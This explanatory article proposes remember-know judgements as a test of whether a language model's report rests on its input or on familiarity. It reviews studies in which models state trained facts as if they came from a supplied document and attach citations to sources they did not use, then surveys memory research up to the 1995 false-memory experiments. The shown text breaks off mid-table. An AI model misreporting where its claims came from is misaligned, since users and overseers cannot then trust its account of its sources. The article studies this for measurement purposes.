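# Remember-know judgements as a test of whether an AI system's report rests on its input or on familiarity

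## Two ways a report about an input can come about

People often ask large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to report what is in a contract, a medical letter or a batch of search results. A sentence in the report can come from the material itself or from what the model learnt in training, and the wording seldom shows which.

Suppose a user gives a model a short company report on Nintendo and asks what the document contains. The model answers that console sales fell over the year and that the company has its headquarters in Kyoto. The fall in sales is in the document. The location of the headquarters is correct but appears nowhere in it. A user who has not read the document cannot tell that only the statement about sales came from it.

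The same thing happens in real conversations. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They split the answers that drew on a web search into single claims and used other models to check each claim against the pages the search returned. About 15 to 20 per cent of the claims, or more, matched none of those pages. The unmatched claims probably came from training, though conversation logs cannot prove it.

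### Input and trained knowledge

A model's input is everything it is given for a task, including documents, images, the results of tools such as web search, and the user's own words. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the text a model can refer to while writing as a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training.

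Trained knowledge, which research papers usually call parametric knowledge, is what a model can produce from its parameters without finding it in the input. Parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and each adjustment makes the correct continuation a little more probable. A model that gets good at continuing "Nintendo has its headquarters in" has in effect stored a fact. Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* describes this kind of recall as a side effect of learning to predict text.

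The input and training both influence a report through the same process. The model uses its parameters to compute each next word from the whole input and the words it has already written. A document that contains "Kyoto" makes "Kyoto" a probable next word, but training may make it just as probable when the document doesn't contain it. The word is the same either way, so it doesn't show which source it came from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) names this problem in its title. Its point, which is close to a matter of logic, is that when reading and recall produce identical sentences, nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the sentence.

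### Grounded and plausibility-driven reports

A grounded report is a statement about the input that depends on what the input contains. If someone edits the document to say that console sales rose, a grounded sentence about sales changes too. A plausibility-driven report is a statement about the input that a model produces because it fits the topic, whether or not the input contains it. The Kyoto sentence is an example. It would have been a good answer to a question about Nintendo, but the user asked about the document.

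Many plausibility-driven reports are factually correct. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls these factual hallucinations when they occur in automatic summaries, and allows that they might improve a summary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a response can also be grounded and still incorrect, because the source itself is wrong. A report can therefore be true or false whether or not its content is in the document.

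| | True of Nintendo | False of Nintendo |
|---|---|---|
| In the document | Sales fell, and the document has the right figure | The document has a misprint, and the model repeats it |
| Not in the document | Headquarters in Kyoto | Headquarters in Osaka |

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, set out a table of this form and then tested how often models land in its lower-left cell. They wrote short texts about everyday activities in which the person had either the name of one of 995 public figures or an invented name. Models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket and country from the text alone, and to answer "cannot determine" where the text gave no evidence. In one text, the singer Sheryl Crow takes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave her occupation as entertainment. Across all the texts without evidence, it filled in the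 real occupation for 17 per cent of the famous names and for none of the invented ones. The texts were otherwise identical, so the difference must come from what the model had learnt about the names. Of the 359 unsupported labels it gave for occupation, age and country, 354 were true, so nearly all of them would have passed a check against an encyclopedia.

In the same experiment, the habit was stronger for more familiar people. The gap between famous and invented names was 31 percentage points for figures with sustained public attention and 7 points for those who had a single month's burst of attention. The habit also grew when the instructions included a warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place. This demand for accuracy made the model rely more on what was true and less on what was in the text, raising the occupation gap from 17 points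 to 26.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, never filled in an occupation, age or country under the standard instructions. All three models kept to the text when it contradicted the facts about a famous person, for instance by making the namesake a plumber in Winnipeg, and the errors came when the text left a detail out.

In ordinary use, a claim's truth is a better guide to its source. Amani and colleagues scored claims for factuality on a scale up to five, and ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 where the attached citation supported them and 2.84 where no retrieved page did. Wang and Song's figure of 98.6 per cent probably differs because of the subject matter, since celebrities' occupations are among the facts that training supplies most reliably, while people tend to search for things that are recent or obscure. A low factuality score may be a reason to suspect that a claim did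 not come from the input, but a high score does not show where the claim came from.

Trained knowledge can also distort how a model reads a text, rather than add a separate fact to it. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) gives the example of a headline announcing that Google would publish its quarterly earnings the next day. The headline is neutral, but a model with a general impression that Google did well that year may call it good news. To measure such effects, Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge thousands of headlines, once as printed and once with the company's name replaced by "Blahblahblah", and simulated trading on the judgements. Within the years covered by the model's training data, trading on the anonymous headlines earned more. Remembering what a share price did next could only have helped the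 model judge the named headlines, so they concluded that general knowledge of the companies was making its judgements worse. This effect was greatest for large firms. Hiding a name may not be enough, because other details can identify a company; according to *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), some later researchers also paraphrase the whole text.

Some sentences in a report rest only partly on the input. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 per cent of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90 per cent. A claim counted as unsupported even if it was true. Adding a sentence that told the models to answer only from the material cut those figures to 0 and 6 per cent. However, the models still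 sometimes stated things with more certainty than the material supported. For example, when the material gave 6.5 as the English score that most programmes require, an answer took the number from the material but presented it as the required score without qualification. This was a pilot with 30 cases, and a stricter judge model found many more of these overstated answers, so their true frequency is uncertain.

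### Support and use

An input supports a claim when it contains evidence for the claim. A model used the input when its claim depended on that evidence. The input contains no evidence for the Kyoto sentence, so the model had none to use. The case is harder when the document and the model's training agree. For example, a document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris". The document supports the answer, but the model would have given the same answer if the document had been about the weather.

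Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They use the phrase "right for the wrong reason" for a model that answers from training and then attaches a document that happens to agree, and the finished answer looks identical to one based on the document.

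To find out whether a model used a document, researchers change the document and ask again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took facts, mostly dates, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced them with false values throughout the passages. The claim had followed the passages if the new answer contained the false value, and had come from training if it kept the original. They discarded answers that fitted neither pattern. Across six open models, none larger than about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims came from training. In the four largest models, at least 89 per cent of those claims still carried a citation.

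In the same experiment, one of the models could produce 220 of the tested claims without any passages, yet 191 of those claims changed when the passages changed. So the fact that a model would have said Paris without the document does not show that it ignored the document. Removing the document leaves the answer the same, but replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" in the document may well change it. An answer that behaves this way fits both definitions given above. It is grounded because it changes when the document is edited, and plausibility-driven because it stays the same when the document is removed.

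Editing a passage is a limited test of whether a model relies on it, because a model may normally rely on a passage but not follow an absurd version of it. The share of claims that matched a model's training instead of the edited passage rose with the size of the edit. In one model, it rose from 4.6 per cent when dates were moved by two to five years to 16.3 per cent when they were moved by more than a century.

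### Hits, false alarms and the likelihood ratio

Psychologists have long had to separate memory of an event from a readiness to say yes. In a typical recognition test, people study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. Calling a studied word "old" is a hit, and calling a new word "old" is a false alarm. A hit rate means little on its own, because someone who calls every word old has a hit rate of 100 per cent.

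The same problem arises in work on models. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied a few words from a claim in a model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that claim, and counted how often it then cited the altered passage. In one version of the test, the rate was 100 per cent even with nothing planted, because the passages were ones the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The rate of 79 to 90 per cent with planted words therefore doesn't show that the words caused the citations. In the version with a sound comparison, where the rate without planting was zero, the model cited the altered passage for roughly one claim in seven on two of the three sets of Wikipedia-based questions.

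The likelihood ratio puts the two rates together. It is the number of times more often a label goes to supplied items than to unsupplied ones:

likelihood ratio = P(label | supplied) ÷ P(label | not supplied)

In a hypothetical test, a model judges whether each of 200 claims about Nintendo appears in a document; 100 do and 100 do not. The model must label each claim it accepts "remember" if it can give details of where the claim appeared, or "know" if it is only sure that the claim was there. The numbers below are invented.

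| Model's response | Of 100 supplied claims | Of 100 unsupplied claims | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| Accepts it and says "remember" | 72 | 6 | 12 |
| Accepts it and says "know" | 18 | 24 | 0.75 |

The hit rate is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate 30 per cent, so acceptance alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Only the acceptances labelled "remember" are evidence that a claim is in the document. If four claims in five are in the document, the odds in favour of any one claim are 4 to 1 before the model answers. They rise to 48 to 1 if the model labels the claim "remember" (a likelihood ratio of 12) and fall to 3 to 1 if it labels the claim "know" (a likelihood ratio of 0.75).

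The labels would have added no information if the model had labelled 60 supplied and 20 unsupplied claims "remember", and 30 supplied and 10 unsupplied claims "know". Each label would then have had a ratio of 3, the same as plain acceptance. The ratio also depends on which unsupplied claims are used. A test full of claims that a model easily rejects, such as that Nintendo mines copper, would inflate it. Familiar unsupplied claims, such as the one about Kyoto, are informative because they fit the topic and the model can produce them from training. Even with such claims, the ratio measures only whether a label tracks support in the input, and testing whether it tracks the model's use of the input also requires edited documents.

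The two labels come from the remember-know task, in which people who recognise an item also say whether they can relive encountering it or are only sure, or have a feeling, that it occurred. There are reasons to doubt that asking a model for such a label would separate grounded reports from plausibility-driven ones. People in a well-known set of experiments from 1995 often claimed to remember words that nobody had presented, and models have described images that nobody supplied. A model's label is also more text, produced from the same input and parameters as the claim it describes. The label may still be informative. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models where their answers had come from. Models that had answered "Paris" generally credited the document when it contained the fact and their own knowledge when it did not. The experiments do not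 establish whether such replies reflect the evidence available or the evidence the model used.

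## What remember and know responses mean and what they measure

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the remember-know task in 1985 to separate two ways of being aware of the past. Someone who remembers a dinner is aware of having been there and relives some part of it. Someone who only knows about the dinner knows that it happened without reliving it, in the way most people know where they were born. Tulving called the first kind of awareness "autonoetic", or self-knowing, and the second "noetic". Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory*, describe remembering as travelling back mentally to experience an event again.

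In Tulving's theory, the two kinds of awareness come from two memory systems. Episodic memory holds events from a person's own life, and semantic memory holds general knowledge. Umanath and Coane (2020), in *Face Validity of Remembering and Knowing*, give two of his examples. What happened on a recent trip to New York is episodic, and the fact that canaries have wings is semantic. People can also know facts about their own past without reliving them. Kihlstrom (2020), in *Varieties of recollective experience*, gives the example of Malvina Dean, the last living survivor of the Titanic. The disaster was an important part of her identity, but she had no recollection of it because she was two months old at the time.

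In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, De Brigard argues that autonoetic consciousness is not a valid construct and questions whether episodic memory requires it. The remember-know task can be useful even if he is right, because researchers can compare people's responses with a record of what those people saw.

### The procedure and its instructions

In the usual version of this recognition test, people first say whether a word is old or new, and if they call it old, they then say "remember" or "know". Some experimenters merge the two steps and offer "remember", "know" and "new" together. *Different definitions of the nonrecollection-based response option(s) change how people use the "remember" response* (Williams and Lindsay, 2019) reports Hicks and Marsh's 1999 finding that merging the steps raised both hits and false alarms.

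Gardiner was one of the first researchers to use the labels with word lists, in *Functional aspects of recollective experience* (1988). Each of 32 students received a booklet of 36 common words. Half wrote a rhyme for each word, and half wrote a word related in meaning. Gardiner told them that he was collecting typical word associations, so they had no reason to memorise anything. An hour later, they looked through the 36 words mixed with 36 new ones, circled those they recognised and wrote R or K beside each.

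The students were to write R if they became aware again of something about the moment they met the word, such as how it looked, something that happened in the room, or what they were thinking. They were to write K if they recognised the word from the booklet but could recall nothing about meeting it. Gardiner illustrated the difference with two questions. People asked for their name normally answer without recalling any particular event, whereas people asked which film they saw last usually recall part of the experience.

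Thinking about meaning improved recognition, but only by increasing remember responses. Know responses were about equally frequent in the two groups, though they still carried some information, since 14 of the 16 students in each group gave more of them to studied words than to new ones. In a second experiment, Gardiner tested some students after an hour and others after a week. After a week, students gave know responses to new words about as often as to studied words, so the likelihood ratio of these responses had fallen to about 1.

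Most later experiments use instructions that the psychologist Suparna Rajaram published in 1993. *The Two Recollections*, by Brainerd, Gomes and Moran, reprints them. Rajaram kept Gardiner's definition of remembering and added that a remembered word should bring back something particular, such as an image, a personal association or the word that came before it. People were to answer "know" if they were "certain of recognizing" a word but nothing specific came to mind.

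Brainerd and colleagues point out that these instructions allow a remember response when a person recollects either that the word itself appeared or only a detail of the study session. Gardiner's own text already lists such details, although Brainerd and colleagues believe that researchers added them to the instructions after 1988. Recollecting only a detail is a less safe basis for the response, because the detail can be genuine but belong to a different word. Someone who heard a woman read out "table" and "sofa" may recall her voice when the unstudied word "chair" appears on the test.

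In most experiments, remember responses are a good guide to what people saw. Brainerd and colleagues summarise a 1996 review by Donaldson of 80 sets of data, in which 93 per cent of remember responses went to studied words. People answered "remember" for 65 per cent of the studied words they recognised and 25 per cent of the new words they mistook for studied ones. If the tests had as many new words as studied ones, these averages imply that a studied word was about 13 times as likely as a new word to get a "remember" response, and 2.4 times as likely to get a "know" response.

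### Two meanings of "know"

Researchers have given "know" two meanings. Rajaram used it to mean "certain", while others have told people to respond "know" when a word merely feels familiar. Williams and Lindsay collected definitions from a range of studies, including one from 1999 in which Dewhurst and Anderson asked for a know response when people recognised a word purely from a feeling of familiarity. Another, by Bastin and Van der Linden in 2003, combined the two meanings and described being sure because of a strong feeling of familiarity.

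The two states are easy to tell apart in everyday life. A man passes a woman in the street and is sure he has met her, though he can't say where. He passes another and finds her face only vaguely familiar. Only the first is a clear case of knowing under Rajaram's instructions, but both count under a familiarity definition.

Strack and Förster objected in *Reporting Recollective Experiences* (1995) that the task's instructions confuse knowledge of a fact with a feeling of acquaintance. In 1996, Donaldson and two colleagues noticed that people who also had to rate their confidence found it hard to say that they knew a word was on the list but were unsure that it was, so the researchers replaced "know" with "familiar".

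Williams and Lindsay tested whether the choice of definition matters. In their first experiment, 435 people saw 48 words, checked half of them for the letter "a" and rated how pleasant the other half were. They all then took a recognition test with the same definitions of "remember" and "guess", but the options between these two varied. Some people had a "know" option that meant being sure, and some had a "familiar" option that meant only a feeling. Others had one option that covered both states, or a separate option for each.

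The definitions affected which labels people chose but had no detectable effect on how well they told studied words from new ones. When the middle option was defined as a feeling of familiarity, people used it for 11 per cent of the words they had rated for pleasantness, compared with 21 per cent when a single option covered both knowing and familiarity. Most of the difference was made up by people choosing "remember" more often under the familiarity definition, although "remember" was defined the same way for everyone.

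Williams and Lindsay attribute the shift to confidence, arguing that people choose the alternative to "remember" more often if it sounds surer. Their results only partly support this. In both experiments, they found no reliable difference in remember responses between people given the sure "know" option and people given the "familiar" option. The reliable differences were mostly between people who had one narrow option and people whose options covered both states. Perhaps people say "remember" less often because the alternatives describe more of their experiences. The definitions did not reliably change how often people claimed to remember new words in either experiment.

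A "guess" option also changes what "know" means, because without one some people use "know" for guesses. Gardiner and two colleagues asked people in 1998 to explain their responses, and one person had guessed that "harp" was on the list because the list seemed to include quite a few musical instruments. This guess is the human equivalent of the statement about Kyoto. The explanations of know responses contained no such inferences. Williams and Lindsay take this to support the view that know responses reflect memory of the list when people can report guesses separately.

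### What the words mean outside the laboratory

People come to the task with their own understanding of "remember" and "know". Umanath and Coane asked memory researchers, other psychologists and lay people what it means to say "I remember" and "I know". The groups broadly agreed with Tulving's original distinction, in which people remember events and know facts. However, memory researchers associated "I know" with familiarity, and lay people did not. Many experiments have therefore used "know" in a sense their participants would not have given it.

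The wording of the question may affect the answer. In a follow-up, *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, researchers asked lay people what remembering and knowing meant to them, instead of what they meant when they said the words. Answers about remembering again concerned events and their details, while answers about knowing most often mentioned familiarity, confidence and mastery of a subject.

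The ordinary sense of "know" would be a problem in a test of a language model, because a model could correctly respond "know" to the claim about Kyoto even though the document does not contain that claim.

Kihlstrom's solution is to give people three labels. "Remember" keeps its usual meaning. "Know" is for being sure a word was on the list in the way people are sure of their own name. "Feel" is for an intuition, like the sense of having met a stranger at a party. Kihlstrom compares the three to the ways students answer a multiple-choice question. They may recall the page of the textbook, simply know the answer, or choose the option that seems familiar.

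In four experiments, people often said "feel" but rarely said "know" about words that had not been on the list. Know responses also distinguished studied words from new ones better than feel responses did. When people studied a list more times, know responses became more common and feel responses fell to zero. A single "know" label that covers both states therefore mixes fairly reliable responses with unreliable ones, and its likelihood ratio will depend on the proportion of each.

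### Instructions, labels and false remembering

The definition of "remember" has varied less than that of "know", but small changes to it also affect people's responses. In 2005, Rotello and colleagues compared Rajaram's instructions with stricter ones, under which people could say "remember" only if they could describe specific details. These people were also told they might have to justify the response. Williams and Lindsay report that the stricter instructions produced fewer false remember responses but also fewer correct ones.

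Umanath and Coane list Geraci and McCabe's 2006 study of the role of instructions in illusory recollection among several in which slight changes to the instructions mattered greatly. In *The influence of instructions and terminology on the accuracy of remember–know judgments* (2009), McCabe and Geraci replaced the labels "remember" and "know" with "Type A memory" and "Type B memory". Both younger and older adults then made fewer false claims of remembering, and overall accuracy rose. The neutral names probably helped because people could not fall back on the everyday meaning of "remember", which is broad enough to cover almost any recognition.

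In their second experiment, McCabe and Geraci told people to say "remember" only if they recollected an experience from the study session. This excludes vivid memories from elsewhere, such as a concert that comes to mind when the word "flute" appears. With this instruction, people gave fewer remember responses and more know responses to both studied and new words. McCabe and Geraci recommend using neutral names for the two responses and instructions that specify the source.

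The same restriction would matter for a language model, because a model can produce plenty of detail about Nintendo and Kyoto from training. Those details would count if the model were told to say "remember" whenever details are available. Asking for details of the document would exclude them, at least in principle.

### The case for two processes

Psychologists disagree about why "remember" responses are more accurate than "know" responses. Dual-process theorists hold that people recognise things either through recollection, which retrieves details of an episode, or through familiarity, a sense of having met something before. They take a remember response as a sign of recollection and a know response as a sign of familiarity without recollection.

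Andrew Yonelinas developed an influential version of this theory. As Kihlstrom explains it, a person either recollects studying a word or does not, but familiarity comes in degrees. A person calls a word old if it is familiar enough.

Suppose that people recollect a studied word with probability R, and that its familiarity passes the cut-off with probability F, whether or not they recollect it. If they say "know" only when recollection fails, then:

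P(remember | studied) = R

P(know | studied) = (1 − R) × F

The rate of know responses is therefore a poor measure of familiarity. When recollection improves, fewer words are left for which a person could say "know", so know responses may become rarer even if familiarity stays the same. To correct for this, researchers divide the know rate by the share of words that did not receive a remember response:

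F = P(know | studied) ÷ (1 − P(remember | studied))

*Eye Movements Predict Recollective Experience* reports that people said "remember" to 57 per cent of the emotional photographs they had seen and 40 per cent of the neutral ones, which left fewer emotional photographs that could receive a know response. People gave know responses to 32 per cent of the emotional photographs and 49 per cent of the neutral ones. Taken alone, these rates would suggest that the emotional photographs were less familiar. The correction gives familiarity rates of 0.74 for the emotional photographs and 0.82 for the neutral ones. The researchers then subtracted the corresponding rates for new photographs, 0.03 and 0.01, and found no difference between the scores.

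Dual-process theorists rely heavily on dissociations, in which a change to an experiment affects only one type of response or shifts the two in opposite directions. In Gardiner's result, for example, thinking about meaning increased only remember responses. Verde (2001), in *The Retrieval Processes That Underlie Remembering and Knowing in Recognition Memory*, found that when the study list contained more items similar to a test item, correct remember responses became less frequent and correct know responses more frequent.

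Gardiner, Gawlik and Richardson-Klavehn (1994) concluded from such evidence that a single quantity, such as the strength of a memory, could not explain the two responses. Gardiner's reason, given in 1988, was that if know responses came from weak memories, the way people studied should have affected those memories at least somewhat.

### The case for one scale

Signal-detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from unreliable evidence, offers an answer to this argument. In its simplest application to recognition, every word on the test produces some amount of memory strength. Studied words produce more on average, but their range overlaps with that of unstudied words. Donaldson and later John Dunn argued that people use this one quantity for both decisions, calling a word old if its strength passes a cut-off and saying "remember" if it also passes a higher one. On this account,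 people say "know" when the strength falls between the two cut-offs.

In a simple version of the model, strengths follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. New words have an average strength of 0, and studied words have an average strength of d. The cut-off for "old" is k, and the higher cut-off for "remember" is r. Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then:

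P(remember | studied) = 1 − Φ(r − d)

P(know | studied) = Φ(r − d) − Φ(k − d)

The rates for new words come from the same formulas with d = 0.

Suppose the cut-offs are 1 and 2. Words that people studied by thinking about meaning have an average strength of 2, and words they studied by rhyming have an average strength of 1. The table shows the percentage of each kind of word that would receive each response.

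| Response | Studied for meaning (average 2) | Studied for rhyme (average 1) | New (average 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Old" in total | 84 | 50 | 16 |
| "Remember" | 50 | 16 | 2 |
| "Know" | 34 | 34 | 14 |

With deeper study, remember responses rise from 16 to 50 per cent, while know responses stay at 34 per cent. The model reproduces Gardiner's pattern even though it contains only one kind of memory. Deeper study lifts some words over the lower cut-off, which makes them know responses, and lifts others over the higher cut-off, which changes them from know to remember responses. In this example, the two movements cancel out, so the percentage of know responses stays the same.

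A drop in average memory strength could also produce Verde's pattern. If interference from similar items reduced the average strength of the well-studied words from 2 to 1.5, remember responses would fall from 50 to 31 per cent and know responses would rise from 34 to 38 per cent. McCabe and Geraci's source instructions may have had their effect by leading people to raise the cut-off for "remember". Raising it from 2 to 2.5 makes remember responses rarer and know responses more common, for both studied and new words.

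The dual-process reading of the table depends on correcting the know rates. Dividing each know rate by the share of words without a remember response gives a familiarity rate of 0.68 for words studied for meaning and 0.41 for words studied for rhyme. So on Yonelinas's assumptions, equal know rates would mean that studying words for meaning had increased familiarity. Gardiner used the uncorrected rates and suggested that know responses might measure a component of memory that the study task did not change.

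These examples show that a dissociation between the two response rates is weak evidence against a single scale, though they do not prove that people use one. A stronger test compares remember and know responses with confidence ratings. If "remember" and "know" are only names for strong and weak memories, both measures should behave the same way. In the standard experiment, people study real and invented words. The pattern of remember and know responses differs between the two kinds of word, but the pattern of "sure" and "unsure" responses does not.

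Geraci, McCabe and Guillory (2009), in *On interpreting the relationship between remember–know judgments and confidence*, found that this result depends on the instructions. They replicated it when they defined "know" as a state of certainty. When their definition did not emphasise certainty, remember and know responses followed much the same pattern as "sure" and "unsure". Williams and Lindsay point out that the instructions for "remember" also differed between the two experiments, so the definition of "know" may not be the whole explanation. The result still makes sense, because people who are allowed to use "know" for words they only think they studied will tend to use it as a lower level of confidence.

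### Weak recollection and strong familiarity

If there is only one scale, two measures of it cannot rank the same two memories in opposite orders. Ingram, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong*, looked for such reversals. People studied words shown in red or blue at the top or bottom of a screen. At test, they rated their confidence that they had studied each word and indicated whether that confidence came from recollection or familiarity. They then tried to recall the word's colour and position.

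When people were unsure but chose recollection, they were less accurate about whether a word was old than when they were sure and chose familiarity, but more accurate about its colour and position. When they chose familiarity, greater confidence went with greater accuracy about whether the word was old, but not about its colour and position. When they chose recollection, greater confidence went with greater accuracy about all three.

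This is hard to explain with the two cut-offs, because they require remember responses always to come from stronger memories than know responses. It also counts against the idea that recollection is all-or-none, since the accuracy of the details rose gradually. Ingram and colleagues prefer an account in which recollection and familiarity both vary continuously. John Wixted, who had earlier defended the single scale, proposed this account with Laura Mickes in 2010. In this account, people add the two signals together to decide whether a word is old, but can assess each separately when asked about it.

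The recollection and familiarity signals add together to determine how confident a person is that a word is old. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one word produces a recollection signal of 1.5 and a familiarity signal of 0.5, and another produces 0.5 and 2.5. The second word has the higher total, 3 against 2, so the person should be more confident that it is old. The first word is still more likely to get a remember response because its recollection signal is stronger, and the person has a better chance of recalling its colour. A remember response can therefore accompany the weaker memory.

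Ingram and colleagues acknowledge that almost all earlier results fit a single scale of memory strength, because remember responses come from stronger memories on average. They changed the usual procedure so that people could report weak recollection and strong familiarity. In the ordinary task, many people may answer "remember" only when they are sure, which makes the label closer to a confidence rating. Williams and Lindsay similarly conclude from their own results that people can distinguish recollection from familiarity, but that the available options influence where they draw the line.

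### Evidence of origin or a second confidence rating

On the one-scale reading, a remember response adds nothing to a sufficiently fine confidence rating, but it can still be useful evidence that a word was studied. In the table above, remember responses are 22 times as frequent for words studied for meaning as for new words, and know responses are 2.5 times as frequent. A high likelihood ratio doesn't prove that a remember response reflects recollection, because a response that only marks high confidence could have one too.

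Such a label can mislead because a word can gain strength from sources other than the list. If words that were not on the list have an average strength of 1.5 because of their associations with other words, 31 per cent of them will pass the cut-off for "remember", and the likelihood ratio will drop from 22 to 1.6. A model's label would have the same defect if the model based it on how well a claim fits the topic, and the claim about Kyoto might easily receive a "remember".

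If remember responses depend on recollection, they are evidence of a memory's origin. The details a person retrieves about an episode usually come from that episode, so retrieving them gives the person a reason to believe that it occurred. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the details are. A strictly all-or-none process would produce no recollection for new words, which is hard to reconcile with the false remembering in the 1995 experiments.

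Researchers can separate the two readings by holding confidence constant. If a remember response is only a second confidence rating, it should reveal nothing further about what a person can retrieve when confidence and accuracy are the same. Williams and Lindsay describe experiments by Wixted and colleagues that made this comparison and found that remember responses still went with better memory for the source. The equivalent test for a model, which does not require it to relive anything, is whether the claims it labels "remember" appear in the document more often than other claims it makes with equal confidence.

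## The 1995 word-list experiments

In most recognition experiments, people say "remember" much more often about words they studied than about new ones. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, found new words for which this was not true. They played students lists of related words. One list had 15 words associated with "sleep", including "bed", "tired", "blanket", "snore" and "pillow", but not "sleep" itself. Many students later wrote down "sleep" as one of the words they had heard, and many who saw it on a recognition test said they remembered hearing it.

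Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure. It is the human counterpart of the claim about Kyoto, because it fits the material and the person already knows it, but nobody supplied it.

### Deese's lists

Roediger and McDermott learned from Tulving about James Deese's 1959 paper, which other researchers had almost ignored, and took their method from it. Deese wanted to predict which wrong words people would add when they recalled a list. He made 36 lists, each containing the 12 words that people most often said in response to a single word. The list for "needle" included thread, pin, eye, sewing, thimble and haystack.

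Some lists led people to recall the missing word and others did not, depending on how often the listed words brought the missing word to mind. The words on the list for "butterfly" were all common replies to "butterfly", but they did not make people think of butterflies, and nobody falsely recalled the word. Deese had one group say what the listed words brought to mind and another group recall the lists. The more often a list's words brought the missing word to mind in the first group, the more often the second group falsely recalled it, with a correlation of 0.87.

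More than sixty years later, Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, found the same asymmetry in recognition. False recognition rose with the strength of the association from the listed words to the lure, but was unrelated to the strength of the association from the lure to the listed words. The same probably applies when choosing claims to test a model, so the claim about Kyoto would be a good lure if a report on Nintendo's sales brings Kyoto to mind, whether or not Kyoto brings Nintendo to mind.

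### False recall and confident false recognition

Roediger and McDermott's first experiment used six 12-word lists, nearly all chosen because they had produced the most errors for Deese. Roediger read them aloud to 36 students in a class on human memory, at one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they could recall with reasonable confidence.

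The students recalled 65 per cent of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40 per cent of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. They wrote other wrong words for only 14 per cent of the lists, so they were not guessing freely. These figures imply that more than nine in ten of the words they wrote down were correct. The lure tended to come late, with 63 per cent of recalled lures in the last fifth of what a student wrote and only 2 per cent in the first fifth.

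The students then saw 42 words and rated each one from 1 (sure it was new) to 4 (sure it was old). A rating of 3 or 4 counted as calling the word old.

| Words on the test | Called old (%) | Sure it was old (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words they had heard | 86 | 75 |
| Critical lures | 84 | 58 |
| Weakly related words, such as "couch" for the "chair" list | 21 | Near 0 |
| Unrelated words | 2 | Near 0 |

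The students' memory was excellent by the usual measure, which compares heard words with unrelated ones. But they could barely tell heard words from critical lures. They were somewhat surer of the words they had heard.

The design may have inflated these errors. The students had already recalled every list, so a student who had written "sleep" during recall might have remembered writing it. On the recognition test, each lure also came right after a group of words that included four related to it. The experiment also could not show how often people would call a word like "sleep" old if they had never heard the list.

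### Remember responses to words nobody spoke

The second experiment dealt with these problems and added remember and know judgements. Roediger and McDermott made 24 lists of 15 words, and each of 30 students heard 16 of them on tape. A tone or a knock after each list signalled whether to recall it or do arithmetic, so students could not listen differently to the lists they would have to recall. They falsely recalled the critical lure for 55 per cent of the lists, and correctly recalled 47 per cent of the words they had heard in the middle of a list.

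The recognition test contained 96 words in random order, half of which the student had heard. The rest were critical lures and ordinary list words, including some from the eight lists that the student had not heard. For each word they called old, students wrote R or K, following instructions modelled on Rajaram's. They were to write R only if they remembered hearing the word on the tape, for example by recalling something distinctive about the speaker's voice. Remembering writing the word down did not count.

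Roediger and McDermott expected most of the false alarms to be know responses. In earlier experiments, including Gardiner's, people had usually labelled their false alarms that way. Theory also supported this expectation. If related words make "sleep" familiar, people should feel that they have encountered it but recall no details of its presentation. Other research had found that memories of real events contain more details of time and place than memories of imagined ones.

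The results did not bear this out. The table gives the percentage of each kind of word that received each response.

| Words on the test | "Old" in total | "Remember" | "Know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard words, list recalled earlier | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| Critical lures, list recalled earlier | 81 | 58 | 23 |
| Heard words, list not recalled | 65 | 41 | 24 |
| Critical lures, list not recalled | 72 | 38 | 34 |
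| Ordinary words from lists the student had not heard | 11 | 2 | 9 |

When students had recalled a list, they said "remember" for 72 per cent of the heard words they recognised and for 72 per cent of the critical lures they called old. When they had done arithmetic instead, the figures were 63 per cent for heard words and 53 per cent for critical lures. Words from unheard lists were the only ones for which false alarms were mostly "know" responses, the pattern found in earlier research.

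Even when students had not heard the related words, they called 16 per cent of critical lures old, compared with 11 per cent of ordinary list words. Hearing the lists must account for most of the rise from 16 to 72 or 81 per cent.

One student said afterwards that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word. She was the only student who never falsely recalled a lure, and Roediger and McDermott replaced her results with another student's.

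### How much a remember response was worth

For lists that students had not recalled earlier, the likelihood ratio for "remember" is about 20 (41 ÷ 2) when the unheard words come from other lists, but only about 1.1 (41 ÷ 38) when they are critical lures.

| Response | Heard words against words from unheard lists | Heard words against critical lures |
|---|---|---|
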